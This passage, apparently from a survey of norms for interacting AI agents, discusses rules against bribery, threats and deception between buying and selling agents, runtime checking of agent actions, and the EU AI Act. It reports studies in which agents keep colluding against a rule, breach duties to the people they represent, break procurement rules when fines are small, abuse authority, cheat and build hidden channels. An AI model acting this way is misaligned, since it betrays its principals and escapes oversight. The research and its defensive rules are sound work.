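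Incentives can also affect behavior after they are removed. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's work. An agent was allowed to accept work only after seeing the complete log of how the other had done it, but the channel between them was too small to carry a log. Rejecting was therefore the only permitted choice, although a reward for correct verdicts usually favored accepting. Cahyono saved the history of 15 pairs per model once both agents had begun to accept, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

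| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| the reward stopped, and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| each forbidden acceptance cost 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| the same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| the reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

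A correct verdict earned 10 points, so the penalty roughly canceled the reward without making rejection much better. Stopping the reward also left the agents with nothing to gain either way. The results therefore show that the agents followed their past practice instead of the rule when the payoffs were about even, not that they acted against a strong incentive.

Repairing the channel worked much better. Once Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could be sent, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Similarly, a company that discovers bribery may need to stop the payments and also clear the buying agent's memory, or remove whatever made the rule impossible to satisfy without refusing good work.

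### Rules for the sender, the receiver or both

A verdict on the sender, i, doesn't settle the verdict on the receiver, j, so the two need separate rules. These rules also differ in what they require in practice.

| Who is bound | What someone must be able to observe | Who can enforce the rule | What goes wrong if nobody else is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sender | the proposal, who sent it, and whether the receiver's principal agreed to it | the sender's operator, or whoever runs the channel | the receiver may accept proposals from senders the rule doesn't reach |
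| the receiver | the proposals it received, the quotes it had, and its order | its principal | senders can keep trying, and can carry out threats against those who refuse |

Norms that bind the sender are especially important for threats, because a successful threat leaves no damage for an inspector to find. But the company usually can't punish a stranger's agent. It has far more control over its own buyer, which it can instruct, monitor or replace.

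If a norm against bribery binds only buyers, a dishonest seller can easily message many of them with offers. If each buyer has a 2% chance of accepting a bribe, a seller that approaches 50 independent buyers has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or roughly 64%, chance that at least one accepts. Copies of the same model are not independent, so they may all refuse, or an offer that works on one may work on most of them.

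Telling a receiver about its duties doesn't guarantee that it will meet them. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly available models that negotiated on behalf of a simulated person. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the agent had breached at least one duty to that person, for example by revealing the limit of what the person would accept. The duties could be met, since simple rule-based agents met them and reached a good result 92% of the time.

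Agents may also be poor enforcers of norms against one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played a game about contributing to a shared pool, in which players could pay to punish or reward others. Human players punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which tested mostly small models, the option to punish reduced contributions slightly, and several models punished generous players more than selfish ones. Larger recent models might do better, but a company shouldn't count on other buyers to discipline a disloyal one.

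The institution around the agents also affects their behavior. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) placed agents in simulated governments with three arrangements of authority and oversight. Depending on the arrangement, the share of runs with abuse of authority or improper exchanges ranged from 0% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 30% to 75% for GPT-5 mini. One small Qwen model reached 100% under all three. A separate model scored the runs, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between them.

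Both rules depend on being able to see what agents tell each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the channels that spread a way of cheating also allowed other agents to notice and resist it. Closing those channels would have removed this check and might not have stopped the cheating, since agents in other cases have found hidden ways to communicate.

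### A pair of rules for the purchasing case

Here is one possible pair of rules for when A and B compete for an order. They are an illustration, not a published standard.

**Sender's rule.** A selling agent may not make anything depend on the order except the terms of sale it offers the company, unless the company has agreed otherwise. It also may not tell the buyer anything it believes to be false.

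The receiver's rule requires the buying agent to take the better quote, counting only the terms offered to the company. If anyone ties something else to the order, the agent must report it and wait for the company's reply before ordering.

The first sentence of the sender's rule covers bribes, threats and blackmail without a list of everything a seller has a right to do. An inspector needs to look only at the proposal to apply it, as with a cap on fines.

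As before, A quotes 100 and B quotes 102. Ordering from A is worth 5 to j, and ordering from B is worth 3. Agent i sells for B.

| What i does | Sender's rule | What j must do | If only i is bound | If only j is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuts the company's price to 98 (incentive) | allowed | order from B | j may stay with A for the lighter paperwork | j must still order from B |
| secretly offers j 4 (bribe) | forbidden | report it, wait, and order from A | if i offers it anyway, j may accept | i breaks no rule by trying |
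| threatens to damage j's van if A gets the order (threat) | forbidden | report it, wait, and order from A unless the company makes an exception | j may give in without telling anyone | i breaks no rule by threatening |

The waiting period also weakens i's influence, which concerns what j will rationally do at the next moment. If the ordering software blocks every order until the company replies, j can't order at that moment. The company then acts before j and can reject B's quote or protect the van, so a proposal by i no longer guarantees anything about j's eventual order.

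The delay works only if reports reach the company, and a bribed buyer has a reason not to report. Letting the company read the messages itself is safer. The rule also leaves some cases unclear. For example, a steel supplier that ties its steel price to the order is offering the company terms of sale, but not for the goods being ordered. Neither sentence of the sender's rule prevents i from buying up A's stock, because that act does not make anything depend on j's choice.

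The receiver's rule follows the duty of loyalty that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes from the law on human agents. Under this duty, the benefits of an agent's work belong to its principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) builds training scenarios around a similar rule, in which an agent facing manipulative messages should base its decisions only on its user's requirements, authorized evidence and reasoning that others can trace. But if j ignored every outside message, it would miss the price cut. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents give in to ultimatums and false urgency, but also includes ordinary requests from the principal so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

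The wording of a rule can also affect whether the receiver follows it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a purchasing job much like j's. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, most models always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B, still complied every time.

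The company could therefore weaken its own rule by telling j about a small fine for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, in which parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

When i threatens j, the company can also change what happens if j refuses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) studies agents with an extra goal that diverts threats. For example, the company could make j care as much about i burning $100 of its own money as about i spending $100 to harm the company. Agent i could then threaten to burn its money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If j refused and i carried out this threat, the company would lose nothing.

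A surrogate goal leaves i's influence over j unchanged but makes a failed threat harmless to the company. It works only if i believes that j has the goal. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of giving language models such a goal in 101 scenarios. Additional training worked well, as did translating the substitute threat into an ordinary one and asking the model to respond to that. Both worked much better than describing the goal in the prompt. The sender's rule would still forbid the threat even if j had a surrogate goal.

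### Checking each action before it happens

AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, applies norms to agents while they are running. It intercepts each tool call and each message from one agent to another, and handles it in three steps:

1. It reduces the action to who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to.
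2. A separate program, which doesn't use the language model, looks up the rules for that action.
3. The system lets the action through or blocks it, and records the decision. If a permission carries an obligation, the system tells the agent and sets a deadline.

AgenticRei blocks any action that a rule does not explicitly permit. A selling agent, for example, would need a rule that permits discounts before it could offer one.

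Other features closely match distinctions drawn earlier. A rule can specify whose approval counts, so a policy could let an auditor offer a test bribe with a credential from the company but not with one from supplier A. One rule can take priority over another, and a dispensation can release an agent from an obligation. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a payments agent may make a large payment only with the treasury's approval, and must then report it to the authorities unless the other party is exempt.

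AgenticRei checks structured actions rather than free text. If selling agents have to make offers through a form that states who benefits, it could block every offer that benefits anyone but the company. A bribe in the body of an ordinary message would be harder to catch, because the system might classify it as "send message". Its rules cover what the acting agent does and don't predict what a message will lead its recipient to do, so they suit the sender's rule above better than a ban on leading buyers to break their duties.

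Joshi and colleagues say that the system doesn't protect an agent's reasoning from manipulation. If i's lie leads j to attempt a forbidden order, the system blocks the order. But if the rules allow j to order from either supplier, an order j places because of a false price goes through. To stop such an order, the company would have to make the system compare the quotes itself.

The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds. However, it only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. It also can't make an agent fulfil an obligation. A buyer told to report a bribe may not report it, so the company should block the order until the report arrives.

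Blocking an action outright prevents it even when it would be justified. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents sometimes ought to break a norm, as when a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger needs urgent medical care. They propose that a monitoring system should waive the penalty for justified exceptions and punish ordinary violations. The company faces the same choice when a buyer is under threat. It can block every order from B until someone replies, or let j order from B at once and explain afterwards.

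### What developers and the EU AI Act require

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not manipulate people, and it should be honest with the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It should also treat instructions from agents other than its principals as information rather than commands. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text.

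Rules like these stop j from obeying i just because i gives an order. A bribe, a threat or a false price instead gives j an apparent reason to do what i wants, so treating it as information does not settle what j should do with it. A company that uses such a model needs its own rule about which reasons count, like the receiver's rule above.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a sender-side rule for the people who supply and use AI systems. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

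The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if nobody intended it, and the influence operator likewise doesn't refer to intentions. The reference to a decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken" resembles strong influence. But the Act protects persons, so if i deceives j and no human makes a decision, i hasn't impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, even though the company pays too much. Other laws, such as those against fraud, may still apply to i's operator. The ban is more likely to apply if i misleads j into giving a human manager false advice.

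*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) translated Article 5 of the Act into standard deontic logic, and automated tools reasoned with it correctly. Representing which agent has a duty was harder. The tools proved most of the axioms of a deontic STIT logic after it was translated, but they couldn't find a model to confirm that the axioms are consistent, presumably because all the logic's models are infinite.

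### How well the logics fit language models

The payoff examples in earlier sections assume that an agent's preferences stay the same when someone rewords a message. Some evidence supports treating language models this way. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts changed the models' choices, and the models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and came closer to game theory's predictions when they deliberated more.

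The fines in the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues are evidence that influence doesn't work only by changing payoffs. A fine for using an uncertified supplier can't make that supplier more attractive in a payoff table. A model might have inferred from the small fine that the rule was unimportant, but then the message changed more than the payoffs. Status can also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) finds that agents in a lower-status role are more likely to comply with unsafe requests, although nobody offers them anything.

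The influence operator still works despite this problem because it only requires marking j's rational choices at each moment. A modeler can treat two wordings of the same offer as different choices by i, and mark j's rational choices differently at the moments that follow. The tree also separates moments with different pasts, so it can represent Cahyono's agents, whose behavior depended on their history. But the problem does undermine any prediction based on the payoffs alone, such as the claim that a reward of 4 and a penalty of 4 will lead j to the same choice.

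The logics also assume that the model includes every option. This was largely true in the experiments by Wang and by Okamoto and colleagues, because the researchers listed the options. Deployed agents may find others, as when agents without a communication channel built their own. An option the modeler left out can make a statement about *all* of j's choices false. For example, "j can only order from B" is false if j can find another seller of A's parts. "Agent i influences j towards B" may be false for the same reason. But "j has a choice that breaks no norm" remains true when j gains more options, provided that they don't change what the original choice leads to. The possibility of missing options is also a reason to prefer AgenticRei's approach of blocking whatever no rule permits, since a list of prohibitions can't cover actions that nobody thought of.

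It can be equally hard to tell whether an option is really open to an agent. Gemma 4 31B lowered its audit estimate in all 38 of Wang's runs where a superior asked it to. When the superior also hinted at a promotion, it complied in only 38% of runs, counting requests to raise the estimate as well as to lower it. A modeler therefore has good reason to include refusal among Gemma's options, even where it never refused.

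The assumption of rational choice fits the experiments least well, because they measure frequencies. If an influencer gets its preferred meeting time in 69.7% of runs, [i infl j]p would require the other 30.3% to be mistakes by the target, and the data don't show that they were. Smith and colleagues measured something closer to a probabilistic version of strong influence, which is how much more often j does p when i tries to influence it than when i behaves normally. This version needs a default for i, which the original definition of strong influence lacks but their comparison runs supply.

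Several results don't depend on rationality. The proof that no agent can guarantee another's deliberate act doesn't use preferences. The violation markers don't use them either, so i's proposal and j's response can each break or comply with a norm, regardless of how j arrived at its response.

Judging responsibility for a particular act becomes harder. When a superior asked for a higher estimate in Wang's experiment, six of the models raised theirs in 25% of runs, compared with 4% when nobody disagreed with them. So about five in six of those increases seem to be due to the request, but we can't tell which ones from the frequencies. If a buyer's disloyal orders followed the same pattern, the company could estimate how many a seller had caused but couldn't blame the seller for any particular order. It could still hold the seller to the sender's rule, because making the proposal breaks that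 rule whatever the buyer does next.
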